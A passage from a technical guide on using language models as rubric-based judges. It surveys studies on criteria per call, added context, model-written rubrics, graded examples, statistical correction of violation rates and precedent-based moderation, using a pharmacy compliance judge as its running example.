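A judge can assess all the criteria in a single call or each one in a separate call. This choice had the largest effect in Huynh and colleagues' study. On the yes/no questions about instruction following, GPT-4o's tau with people fell from 0.464 when each question had its own call to 0.167 when all the questions shared one, and Llama's fell from 0.445 to 0.166. In the shared calls, the judges' probabilities were heavily skewed towards "yes".

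The effect on essays was much smaller. Across both judges and all the individual qualities, separate calls were significantly better in 17 of 26 comparisons and the shared call in 4, and no difference was larger than 0.06. Huynh and colleagues attribute the general pattern to confirmation bias, where an early impression of a text carries over into later answers.

Teachers and examiners call a similar problem the halo effect, in which one strong quality raises the marks for the others. It isn't clear that language models show it more than people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 model judges on essays and found that the result depended on the statistical calibration. Under one calibration, the average judge showed about as much halo as the more halo-prone human raters. Under another, no judge showed more than the most halo-prone human rater.

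Judging all the criteria in one call seems to hurt small models the most. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, output "true" more often at every position in the rubric, especially the early and middle ones. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

If "yes" means that a reply obeyed a rule, a compliance judge with this lean towards "yes" will miss violations. The repaired pharmacy questions use "yes" for a violation, so the same lean would produce false flags, which do less harm. However, nobody has shown whether judges favour the word "yes" or are lenient towards the text in general, and a lenient judge would miss violations under either wording. The pharmacy would have to test this on its own transcripts.

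Newer judges are better at grading several criteria in one call when the text is short. Peng and colleagues varied the number of criteria per call for six models from 2025 and 2026. On research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), accuracy rose or fell only slightly. On coding transcripts of about 49,000 tokens, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more.

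*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three recent low-cost judges on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, both with one criterion per call and with the whole rubric in one call. Its main conclusions about how such judges compare with cheaper classifiers were the same either way. Whole-rubric calls cost about 45% less for the OpenAI and Google judges and 18% less for the DeepSeek one.

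Using a separate call for each criterion is the safer default, and the extra cost is trivial for two questions about a short customer chat. A developer with thirty criteria has more reason to try putting several in each call, and can run both versions on the same graded transcripts to measure any loss of accuracy.

### How much context to add

Human graders usually know things that the rubric leaves out. They may have had training, seen sample papers, or picked up conventions about what to overlook. Giving the judge some of this knowledge can help. Huynh and colleagues edited their essay rubrics to add three graded essays (one strong, one middling and one weak) and background from the raters' guidelines, such as the rule that an unfinished essay should be scored on what the student had written. With GPT-4o, the edited version had a significantly higher tau than the plain one on all 13 essay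 qualities, with gains between 0.012 and 0.110. On word choice in the argumentative essays, tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554.

The same edits did little for Llama, which improved significantly on two qualities and got worse on three. They made almost no difference to GPT-4o on instruction following (0.464 before and 0.471 after). Huynh and colleagues suggest this is because the essay examples answered the same assignment as the essay under review, while the instruction-following examples came with different questions. The experiment added background and examples together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

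A related result suggests that sample essays help more when notes explain their scores. The overall essay rubrics came with 10 to 18 sample essays. When Huynh and colleagues cut these to three, GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.437 to 0.387 and from 0.695 to 0.687 on the two sets whose samples had such notes. It rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on the set whose samples had none. That set also had the only rubric written for a specific assignment, which may explain the difference instead.

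Missing conventions may also explain why judges are often harsher than people. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, people placed 36.3% of their ratings of English learners' essays in the top two of five levels, while none of the three language model judges placed more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria omit, but they did not test this. Missing conventions can't fully explain the gap, because one of the classifiers in the same study came close to the raters' own level of agreement using the same text.

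General instructions about strictness are less dependable than specific background, because an instruction that improves one judge's accuracy can reduce the accuracy of the model that replaces it. Peng and colleagues told judges to mark a criterion as met only if the output satisfied it explicitly and completely. On coding transcripts, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, by 9.2.

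For the pharmacy, the most useful context is probably the label. Without it, the judge can answer question 1 only from memory. The pharmacists' rulings on borderline cases, in a sentence each, come next. A persona or a long introduction about the importance of patient safety doesn't help the judge tell a passing answer from a failing one.

### Who writes the text

Language models write fluent rubrics in seconds, and several teams have let them draft or improve the criteria. The results range from harmless to very bad.

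People wrote all the criteria in Sharma and colleagues' benchmark. One expert drafted them, a second revised them with the first, and a third made a final check. Adding a few short examples in brackets to each criterion raised the judges' yes/no agreement with people by 1 to 3 points, but having a language model expand each criterion with its own qualifiers and examples lowered agreement by 19 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues think the expansions shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis. In the RAND comparison, metaprompting also nearly quadrupled the average error on replies to harmful requests, although it did almost no harm on school essays.

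A model can rewrite a rubric without this kind of harm if it adds nothing. Han and Kim told Claude Opus 5.5 to rewrite whole rubrics once without introducing new concepts. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three of their datasets, so the rewriting didn't help either.

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, a description of each of four tasks and had them write their own criteria. The models typically proposed five to eight criteria per task, most of which matched something in the human rubric. To see whether other models would understand these criteria, Siro and colleagues had different models score the same outputs with the rubrics GPT-4o and Llama had written. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores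 have nothing in common.

For replies in casual conversation, agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81 with Llama's criteria and between 0.40 and 0.78 with GPT-4o's. For summaries of biomedical papers, it was below 0.2 on every criterion from either model. Agreement on "accuracy" was 0.07 with Llama's version and 0.16 with GPT-4o's. So even when a model consistently applies a criterion it wrote, another model may interpret it differently, at least in a specialist field.

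Who wrote the rubric may not be the main cause, though. When the same models used the human rubric, their scores for the biomedical summaries correlated with people's at between −0.09 and 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for conversation. These models, all from 2024, were probably bad at judging biomedical summaries.

Han and Kim's main experiment uses disagreement among judges to find where a rubric needs repair. They used five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and three datasets with human ratings: news summaries, HealthBench conversations and chatbot dialogue. They divided the rubrics into 75 small criteria and had the judges apply them to a fifth of the items. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, up to five per rubric and never more than half, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons but no human ratings. As a control, it made the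 same kind of edit to an equal number of other criteria, picked at random.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges, correcting for chance like Cohen's kappa but working for any number of raters. On news summaries, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. The random edits produced almost no gain, so the improvement depended on which criteria the editor rewrote. But the judges did not agree more with the human experts. Tau with the experts' ratings changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

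On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to count under the rules Han and Kim had set in advance. The HealthBench test was weak because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the targeted edits than after the random ones, though each difference could be due to chance.

The editor could not know which reading of an unclear criterion the human raters intended. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear criteria, then clarifying them with a small set of human verdicts or the raters' original instructions. In the pharmacy's case, several judges would probably split over the parent of the 30 kg child, so that transcript would be a good one to show the pharmacists. Without their input, an editing model might add the sentence "Quoting any part of the label is allowed."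 The judges would then agree that the reply complies, but the pharmacists would still call it a violation.

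## Choosing and supplying graded examples

Once the pharmacists have ruled on the transcript with the parent of the 30 kg child, it becomes a graded example. Besides using it to add a sentence to the rubric, the pharmacy can put a few such examples in every prompt, search a larger collection for examples similar to the case being judged, train a judge on them, or use them to correct the judge's figures afterwards. These methods differ a lot in how many human verdicts they need and how much work they require when the policy changes.

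### Four ways to use graded examples

The simplest method is to put the same few examples in every prompt. The pharmacists need to grade only a few transcripts, and anyone can change the set by editing the prompt. The main drawback is a longer prompt on every call. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry test, one run cost $0.51 without examples and $0.92 with five examples per criterion.

A developer can instead retrieve precedents, so that the prompt contains examples chosen for each new transcript. The search usually turns every transcript into a list of numbers representing its meaning and returns the precedents closest to the new one. Retrieval needs a larger collection, because the search can only find what is there, and it needs more upkeep. If the policy changes, someone has to find and regrade every affected precedent, or an outdated verdict may turn up in a prompt months later. The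 developer must also decide whether the judge has to follow the precedents it sees, which would make them binding.

Training changes the model itself, so the prompt can stay short and the judge can be small and cheap to run, but training takes hundreds or thousands of verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch compare their chemistry results with those of a small model that Sonkar and colleagues trained in 2024 on about 1,000 graded answers. The trained model was right in 86.8% of decisions, compared with 80.7% for the prompted judge with five examples. But when Sonkar and colleagues trained on three of the four exam questions and tested on the fourth, accuracy was only 61% to 69%, lower than the prompted judge's 78.0% with no examples. A pharmacy that trains a judge will probably have to grade more examples and retrain it whenever it adds a rule.

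Even on familiar questions, trained models don't always score answers better than prompted ones. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) used 1,001 interview answers from applicants to healthcare courses, which experts had scored from 1 to 7 on qualities such as empathy. It measured agreement with the experts using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The best basic trained model averaged 0.32, while a prompted model with three examples per quality averaged 0.62. The prompted model was much larger than the trained ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about training itself.

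Statistical correction uses a graded sample to measure how often the judge errs, then adjusts the overall rate of violations that the judge reports. It can help a manager estimate how often the assistant breaks the policy, but it can't help decide whether to send a particular reply, because it doesn't change individual verdicts.

| Method | Human verdicts needed | Running cost | Work after a policy change |
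|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples in the prompt | A handful, rarely more than 20 | A longer prompt | Edit the prompt |
| Retrieved precedents | A collection that covers the common kinds of case | A search and a longer prompt | Regrade or remove every affected precedent |
| Trained judge | Hundreds or thousands | A training run, then cheap calls | Regrade the data and train again |
| Statistical correction | A representative sample with enough violations in it | None per call | Grade a new sample under the new policy |

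### Testing rubrics and examples separately

In *Examining LLM Prompting Strategies for Automatic Evaluation of Learner-Created Computational Artifacts*, Tian, Mannekote and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest test of what graded examples add to a good rubric, though with a model that is now long out of date. They collected 75 simple chatbots, most of them made by middle-school pupils at summer camps, and had GPT-4 score a test set of these from 1 to 4 on five features. For each feature, GPT-4 received a written rubric, four graded examples (one for each score), both, or neither. The table gives GPT-4's quadratic weighted kappa with the human grader, and the agreement between two people.

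| Feature | Neither | Rubric only | Examples only | Both | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.325 | 0.623 | 0.698 | 0.645 | 0.820 |
| Reply when the bot is lost | 0.252 | 0.750 | 0.781 | 0.797 | 0.984 |
| Follow-up turns | 0.154 | 0.244 | 0.230 | 0.388 | 0.805 |
| Sample user phrases | 0.168 | 0.325 | 0.409 | 0.479 | 0.808 |
| Responses | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.094 | 0.715 |
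| Average | 0.196 | 0.409 | 0.455 | 0.481 | 0.826 |

The rubric or the examples alone more than doubled the average agreement, and adding the other then helped much less. Examples alone beat the rubric alone on four of the five features, but the margins were small given how few chatbots there were. The examples also included the human grader's reasons, which can state a rule in words, so the "examples only" column doesn't show how well verdicts without reasons would work.

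One greeting in the test began "Hey, bro!" and offered a quiz about games. The human grader gave it a 4 because it told users what to expect. With neither a rubric nor graded examples, GPT-4 gave it a 2, citing the informal language. It gave the greeting a 3 with either one alone and a 4 with both. A judge without a full standard tends to add its own criteria, and a judge of pharmacy replies could add criteria for tone or politeness.

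Graded examples can also suggest the wrong standard. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model of that period, write analytic rubrics for 12 school science questions, and used F1 to measure how well its rules matched the experts' rules. F1 was 0.664 when the prompt included the experts' rubrics for the other 11 questions, and fell to 0.350 when it also included up to five graded answers to the question at hand.

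Many of the worse rules only listed things an answer should mention. One question asked pupils to explain how heating water changes the movement of its molecules, and the language model proposed the rule "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating." Pupils who mention the right things have usually understood the explanation, so a rule like this can score ordinary answers fairly well. But a pupil could satisfy it without explaining anything.

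Mixtral graded answers slightly less accurately with rubrics it had written after seeing graded answers (48.4%) than with rubrics it had written without them (49.4%). In this experiment, seeing graded answers moved the model's stated criteria further from people's, though a model may also apply rules it doesn't write down. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether including examples in a grading prompt makes verdicts worse.

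Both of these results come from models that are now outdated. More recent tests mostly keep the rubric and vary the examples. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry test, which used 27 yes-or-no criteria and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the benefit of examples levelled off quickly. In an exploratory run, accuracy was 77.2% with no examples, 79.0% with three, 80.0% with five, 79.7% with ten and 80.8% with twenty. Repeated runs with five examples differed by as much as a point, so the last few figures are hard to tell apart.

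Five examples also failed to correct one error. One criterion asked whether an answer partially explained the link between potential energy and ionization energy, and the judge agreed with the human grader on only 5 of 32 answers. It kept giving credit where the grader had not. The rubric also had a criterion for a full explanation, worth twice as much. Perhaps the grader treated the two criteria as alternatives, while the judge credited a full explanation under both. If so, a sentence in the rubric saying that the criteria were alternatives would probably have helped more than the five examples.

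Rao and Callison-Burch removed three graded examples from the prompts of three judges on a second dataset, of 100 chatbot conversations. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 2.1 for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each version once and used reference labels generated by a language model, so the results are weak evidence about any one judge, but they are still a reason to test examples on the judge that will use them.

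The gains were larger in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), where the examples were much closer to the case being judged. Judges had to decide whether an AI agent's response leaked private information or omitted something the task needed. They saw varying amounts of human annotation on other responses to the same scenario. Average kappa with the researchers' own labels rose from 0.45 with the least annotation to 0.59 with the most for leaks, and from 0.29 to 0.47 for omissions. Agreement also rose between every pair of judges. The comparison with the researchers' labels covers only 60 responses, but it fits the finding by Huynh, Shelby and colleagues that sample essays helped when they answered the same assignment as the essay being graded.

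In *Can Artificial Intelligence Replicate Human Grading?*, Scorza, Cassano and Di Blas tried scored examples on one university course and a rubric on another, so any difference in results could come from the courses rather than the formats. The better evidence suggests that a judge that already has a clear rubric gains a few points from general examples, and possibly much more from examples that share the case's facts.

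### Using hundreds of examples

Current models can read very long prompts, so a developer could put hundreds of graded examples in each call. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested up to 512. GPT-4o twice rated answers to 200 school maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed between the two runs. The ratings became more consistent as the number of examples grew, but there was no further gain at 256 and 512.

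This finding does not show whether the judge agrees with people, because a model wrote the ratings and reasons in the examples, without seeing any examples itself. Song and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4o compare the explanations it gave with and without examples, and it preferred those it gave with many examples. A judge could pass both tests while becoming more likely to repeat its own mistakes.

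Adding more questions and answers without ratings made almost no difference to consistency, so the benefit seems to come from showing how the scale is applied. Repeating the experiment with human verdicts would be worthwhile, though few organizations have 512 of them available for a prompt.

### Which examples to choose

An example set should cover every verdict the judge can return. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood tested this on one of their interview questions, about consoling a grieving friend. Without examples, the model's kappa with the experts was 0.215. Adding one low-scoring, one middling and one high-scoring answer raised it to 0.363. Sets with only high or only low answers did worse. The model already scored too generously, and high examples reinforced this, while low examples didn't show what a top answer looked like.

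Scorza and colleagues also found that their judge was least accurate at the two ends of the scale, where it had to recognize partial understanding in weak answers and originality in strong ones. A compliance judge has only two verdicts, but the same problem arises with each criterion. If its examples include no violation of the second question in the pharmacy's rubric, for instance, it has to guess what one looks like.

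Adding a fourth or fifth example lowered agreement in the interview study, because the model's scores drifted towards that of the last example in the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash did not have this problem with 20 examples in the chemistry test, so the limit is probably specific to the Llama models that Huynh, Guerin and Callwood used. A developer can find the limit for a particular judge by adding a few examples at a time and checking the verdicts on fresh transcripts.

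Borderline cases are more informative than typical ones, but searching for similar cases doesn't reliably find them. In the interview study, most applicants had done fairly well, so the three most similar answers usually all had high scores, and the examples again covered only part of the scale. The best version of retrieval started with the low, middle and high examples and substituted the retrieved answer for the one with the matching score. It reached 0.329, still slightly below the fixed set.

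Two texts can also be similar in meaning but deserve different verdicts. When Huynh, Guerin and Callwood grouped sentences by meaning, "moving toward the friend" and "walking away from the friend" ended up together, although one suggests empathy and the other a lack of it. In the pharmacy example, "the label says 10 ml" and "give your son 10 ml" would probably count as similar too.

Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, turn this weakness into a method. They look for boundary pairs, which are two answers with very similar meanings and different grades. Their program, GUIDE, works in rounds:

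1. A language model writes a reason for each graded answer that has none.
2. The program tries out sets of examples and measures the judge's accuracy with each set on separate graded answers. It changes the best set by adding or swapping in an answer that closely resembles one already there but earned the next grade up or down.
3. Among equally accurate sets, it prefers the one with more boundary pairs, and then the smaller one.
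4. The model rewrites the reasons with the best set in view. Each must explain why the answer earned its grade and not the one above or below.

Chu and colleagues tested GUIDE on physics and chemistry answers and on teachers' knowledge of how to teach. It graded significantly better than standard retrieval, including on borderline answers. Their results support using pairs, reasons and repeated testing together. A developer with a small example set can do the most important parts by hand.

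When graded examples illustrate a policy, the people who gave the verdicts should also write the reasons. GUIDE's model is given the correct grade before it writes its explanation, so it can produce a plausible reason that the grader never had. A wrong reason could mislead the judge on the next case even if the example's verdict is right. Writing a sentence for each of six transcripts would take a pharmacist a few minutes.

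### Examples for the pharmacy

The pharmacy's original four transcripts have a flaw that is easy to overlook. In both violations the user mentions a health problem, kidney trouble in one and back pain in the other, and in both compliant transcripts the user doesn't. A judge could therefore learn to flag any conversation about a health problem. This is the same kind of shortcut as Mixtral's rule about water molecules, and a better set would rule it out:

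| Transcript | Verdict | Pharmacists' reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks what dose the ibuprofen packet gives for adults. The assistant quotes the packet. | Complies | The dose is on the label, and the reply does not choose one for the user. |
| A user asks how much of a medicine adults usually take. The assistant gives a figure from a textbook. | Violates | The label does not print this dose. The reply would break the rule even though it is about nobody in particular. |
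| A parent asks about a child of 30 kg. The assistant points to the 30 kg row of the label's table. | Violates | The dose is on the label, but the reply picks it out for this child. |
| A parent asks the same question. The assistant quotes the whole table. | Complies | The reply leaves the parent to find the row. |
| A user of 70 with kidney trouble asks how much ibuprofen to take. The assistant recommends half the label dose. | Violates | The reply picks out a dose for this user, and the label does not print it. |
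| The same user asks the same question. The assistant says that it cannot recommend a dose. | Complies | The reply states no dose. |

The last four transcripts form two boundary pairs. The user's question is the same within each pair, so only the assistant's reply can explain the difference in verdict. The second and third transcripts each fail only one of the rubric's two questions, which shows the judge that failing either one is enough for a violation.

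If the pharmacy uses a separate call for each question, the graded examples in each call should show the verdict on that question, not the overall verdict. The reply that points to the 30 kg row passes the first question and fails the second. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood similarly chose a separate low, middle and high answer for each quality they scored.

Half of the examples are violations, compared with 10% of the pharmacy's real transcripts. The balance of verdicts in the examples can influence a judge, so the pharmacy should check that the judge doesn't flag too many transcripts. If the pharmacists can't write down why the two transcripts in a pair get different verdicts, the policy is unclear on that point, and they should clarify it before adding more examples.

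### Correcting the judge's rate

Suppose the pharmacy now runs its judge on 1,000 new transcripts and the judge flags 20%. The true violation rate is probably not 20%, because the judge misses some violations and flags some compliant replies. The pharmacy can estimate both error rates from the 200 transcripts its pharmacists have graded. On those transcripts, the judge's recall was 0.70, and its specificity, the share of compliant replies it passes, was 170/180, or 0.944.

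If $v$ is the true rate of violations, $r$ is recall and $s$ is specificity, the judge's flags consist of the violations it catches and the compliant replies it wrongly flags. The share $f$ that it flags is therefore

$$f = r\,v + (1-s)(1-v)$$

Solving for $v$ gives

$$v = \frac{f + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

For the new batch, this is (0.20 + 0.944 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.944 − 1), or about 22%. The formula gives 10% for the original sample, where the judge flagged 12%, and this matches the pharmacists' 20 violations in 200. With these error rates, the judge reports too many violations when the true rate is below about 16% and too few when it is above.

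Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. Lee and colleagues used 10% of a set of human votes about six chatbots to measure GPT-4.1-mini's errors, and the rest to test the correction. It brought the estimated win rates of all six chatbots closer to those from the human votes.

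The correction allows for a change in the rate of violations, but it assumes that the judge's recall and specificity are the same in the new batch as in the graded sample. Suppose an update to the assistant makes its dose recommendations subtler, and recall falls to 0.50. If the judge then flags 20% of replies, about 32% actually break the policy, but the pharmacy would still report 22% and could not detect the error from the judge's output.

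People who use the correction don't always check this assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether the comments in 65,704 pairs, taken from reviews of scientific papers, made similar points. The researchers estimated its recall at 0.871 and its specificity at 0.968 from 164 graded pairs. None of the graded pairs had two comments written by people, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates applied to such pairs too, which they call "plausible but untested".

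The estimate of 22% is also less precise than it looks. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance that combines the uncertainty in all three inputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat v) \approx \frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\hat v)^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_c} + \hat v^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_v}}{(r+s-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of new transcripts, and $m_c$ and $m_v$ are the numbers of compliant and violating transcripts in the graded sample. With adjustments for small samples, the pharmacy's 95% interval runs from about 15% to 33%. Running the judge on more transcripts would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only narrow the interval to 16% to 32%. About 60% of the variance comes from the recall estimate, which is based on only 20 graded violations. With 100 graded violations and the same recall, the interval would be 16% to 29%.

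Fresh human grading may be better for a single batch. If the pharmacists graded 200 of the new transcripts at random and found 45 violations, the interval would be 17% to 29%, without any assumption about the judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on chatbot votes and found none accurate enough for the correction to beat human grading with the same number of verdicts, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The correction becomes worthwhile when the pharmacy can reuse the same 200 verdicts for many batches.

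If the pharmacists do grade part of the new batch, another method makes better use of their verdicts. It adds the judge's flag rate on the whole batch, minus its flag rate on the graded part, to the rate the pharmacists found. This method suits a graded sample drawn from the batch itself. Applied to the old sample, it would give 10% + (20% − 12%) = 18%, which is too low if the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

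Comparing two versions of the assistant is even riskier, because the judge may be better at judging one than the other. In an example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

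The correction made things worse because it divides by Youden's J (recall plus specificity minus 1), and dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the assumed rates. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. The pharmacy's judge has a J of 0.64, but Mistral Large had 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring each model's error rates separately removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Adjusting human grades of each model's own answers got the direction right, although it exaggerated Gemma's lead.

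Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval for each system, along with the difference between the two values. A large difference warns that a shared correction may mislead, but a small one doesn't rule that out. In maths, the two models performed almost equally and the judge's J didn't clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

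*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends a paired audit when a developer has the resources for one. In a paired audit, people grade both systems on the same items. In that study, the corrected difference between two test conditions had an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, too wide to tell which was higher. The pharmacy could run such an audit by sending the same customer questions to both versions of its assistant and having the pharmacists grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

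## Comparing the two formats on policy compliance

Three recent experiments compare written rules with past decisions in content moderation, where a platform decides whether a post breaks its rules. Moderation is closer to the pharmacy's task than essay marking is, because the judge must apply a policy and give a verdict that somebody will act on. The results seem to conflict. Past decisions beat written rules by more than 20 percentage points in one experiment and tied with them in another. In the third, adding past decisions to the rules helped one system a great deal and another much less.

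### Letting past decisions determine the verdict

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo decide whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. A decision was correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done. The model also rated the toxicity of other social media posts from 1 to 5. The correct rating was the average from one of two groups, either people who had seen toxic content online but had never been its target, or people who had both seen it and been its target.

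When the model worked from written rules, it received them in a single call and gave its verdict. The rules were each community's published guidelines or, for toxicity, a list adapted from the instructions that the original raters had received. When it worked from past decisions, the procedure had three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** A program finds the 15 past cases whose meaning is closest to the new one.
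2. **Selection.** In a separate call for each of the 15, the model sees the new case, the past case and the past decision, and answers whether the past case is relevant.
3. **Derivation.** A program takes the most common decision among the relevant cases. If there is a tie, or if the model found no case relevant, the closest case decides.

The model never gives its own verdict in this procedure. Chen and Zhang also ran a version in which people chose the relevant cases. The table shows how much more accurate, in percentage points, the verdicts were with past decisions than with written rules.

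| Group | Language model | People |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +32.9 | +16.0 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.9 | +23.3 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +10.6 (not significant) | +3.3 (not significant) |
| Toxicity, seen but never targeted | +23.6 | +16.7 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | +20.8 | +19.1 |

These differences are large, but the design favoured past decisions in two ways. The model answered 15 questions about each case when it used past decisions and only one when it used rules, so some of the gain may come from pooling many answers. Chen and Zhang also used the same toxicity rules for both groups, although they had picked the groups because earlier research found that the two rate posts differently. A judge following those rules could not give the same post a 2 for one group and a 4 for the other.

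Accuracy levelled off at about three retrieved cases for one toxicity group and five for r/Coronavirus, but it was still improving at ten for r/Games. Results were erratic with one or three cases.

### Binding and advisory precedents

In law, a precedent is an earlier case that serves as an example or a rule for later ones. In common-law countries, it can oblige a judge to follow a decision the judge disagrees with, as Caputo (2024) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. The precedents in Chen and Zhang's procedure are binding in roughly this sense, since the verdict follows automatically once the model has decided which cases apply. In most prompts with graded examples, the examples are only advisory, and the model can return a verdict that departs from them.

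Suppose a parent tells the pharmacy's assistant that a child weighs 25 kg, and the assistant points to one row of the label's table. The search returns the 30 kg transcript, which the pharmacists marked as a violation, and four compliant transcripts in which the assistant quoted a label without picking out a dose. The verdict is "violates" if the judge selects only the 30 kg transcript, but "complies", by four votes to one, if it selects too loosely and includes all five because they all concern doses on labels. Since about 90% of the pharmacy's transcripts comply, a judge that selects too loosely would usually miss violations.

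Chen and Zhang's human experiment provides the only direct evidence on whether binding helps. They recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd-workers, each of whom judged ten cases using either rules or precedents. Those given precedents marked which of the 15 precedents applied, then gave their own verdict, which could differ from the precedents they had selected. Their answers therefore produced both a binding verdict, calculated from the selected precedents, and a free one.

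In four of the five groups, the binding verdicts were significantly more accurate than those of people who used rules, while the free verdicts were not detectably better. People could apparently recognize a relevant case and still follow their own taste. In the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, free verdicts beat rules by 20.0 points, and binding ones gave no significant improvement. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's moderators are lenient in ambiguous cases, which may leave less for precedents to clarify.

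This evidence is thin. The human result for r/Coronavirus rests on a single batch of ten comments, and Chen and Zhang compared each kind of verdict with rules but didn't report a test comparing binding verdicts with free ones. They also couldn't try advisory precedents with the language model, because they couldn't fit all the cases into its context window. Current models accept far longer prompts, so somebody could now test advisory precedents quite cheaply.

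Binding precedents repeat old mistakes. They may also constrain a language model less than the name suggests. The selection prompt includes the past decision, so a model that already leans towards "keep" could call the "keep" cases relevant and dismiss the others. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes this discretion by counting a vote from every stored case that is similar enough to the new one, but a poor measure of similarity then leads directly to wrong verdicts. The paper also tests this system after a policy change.

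### ModerationBench: a full policy against a hundred examples

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared the formats on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many of them with images. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has four sets of 1,000 posts:

- random posts;
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had flagged;
- posts that closely resembled flagged ones but had no flag;
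- posts from verified organizations such as universities and news outlets.

Two of the researchers labelled every post according to Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed at a kappa of 0.81.

The written standard was about 3,000 words long. It contained a definition of each harm label, Bluesky's community guidelines, and detailed rules on what each label covers. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues assembled the detailed rules from other documents and used a language model to draft many of them.

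The example format kept the short label definitions but replaced the rest of the policy with ten posts for each of nine harm labels and ten safe posts. These were chosen in three ways: at random, by picking the most typical posts for each label, or by retrieving the posts most similar to the one under review. Typical examples worked best. The table compares them with the full policy on the random posts.

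| Model | Standard | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Typical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Typical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typical examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

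Few of the random posts were harmful, so these scores depend on a small number of cases. Majumdar and colleagues give the share as 2.7% in one place and about 2.4% in another, and the recall figures are consistent with 24 harmful posts. If that is right, Gemini caught 16 of the 24 with either standard and wrongly flagged 13 harmless posts with the policy and 14 with the examples, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 comes from a single post.

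Despite the similar F1 scores, the two formats also produced very different behaviour. By the same calculation, Gemma caught 16 harmful posts with the policy and 22 with the examples, but its false flags rose from 22 to 48. Its F1 is lower with examples, but a pharmacy more worried about missed violations than false flags might well prefer that version. On the flagged posts and their lookalikes, where harm is common, the two formats' F1 scores differed by at most 0.03 for all three models. Other open-weight models, including Qwen 3.5, did worse with examples than with the full policy.

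Examples were much more expensive than the full policy. Judging all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost about $41 with the full policy, $113 with typical examples and $494 with the most similar ones. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the costs were $63, $2,001 and $2,553. Gemma ran on the researchers' own hardware and was about 6.5 times slower with typical examples. Similar examples cost the most partly because they change with every post, so the system can't reuse its processing of the earlier part of the prompt. Images also accounted for much of the expense, so the increase would be smaller for a pharmacy with short text transcripts.

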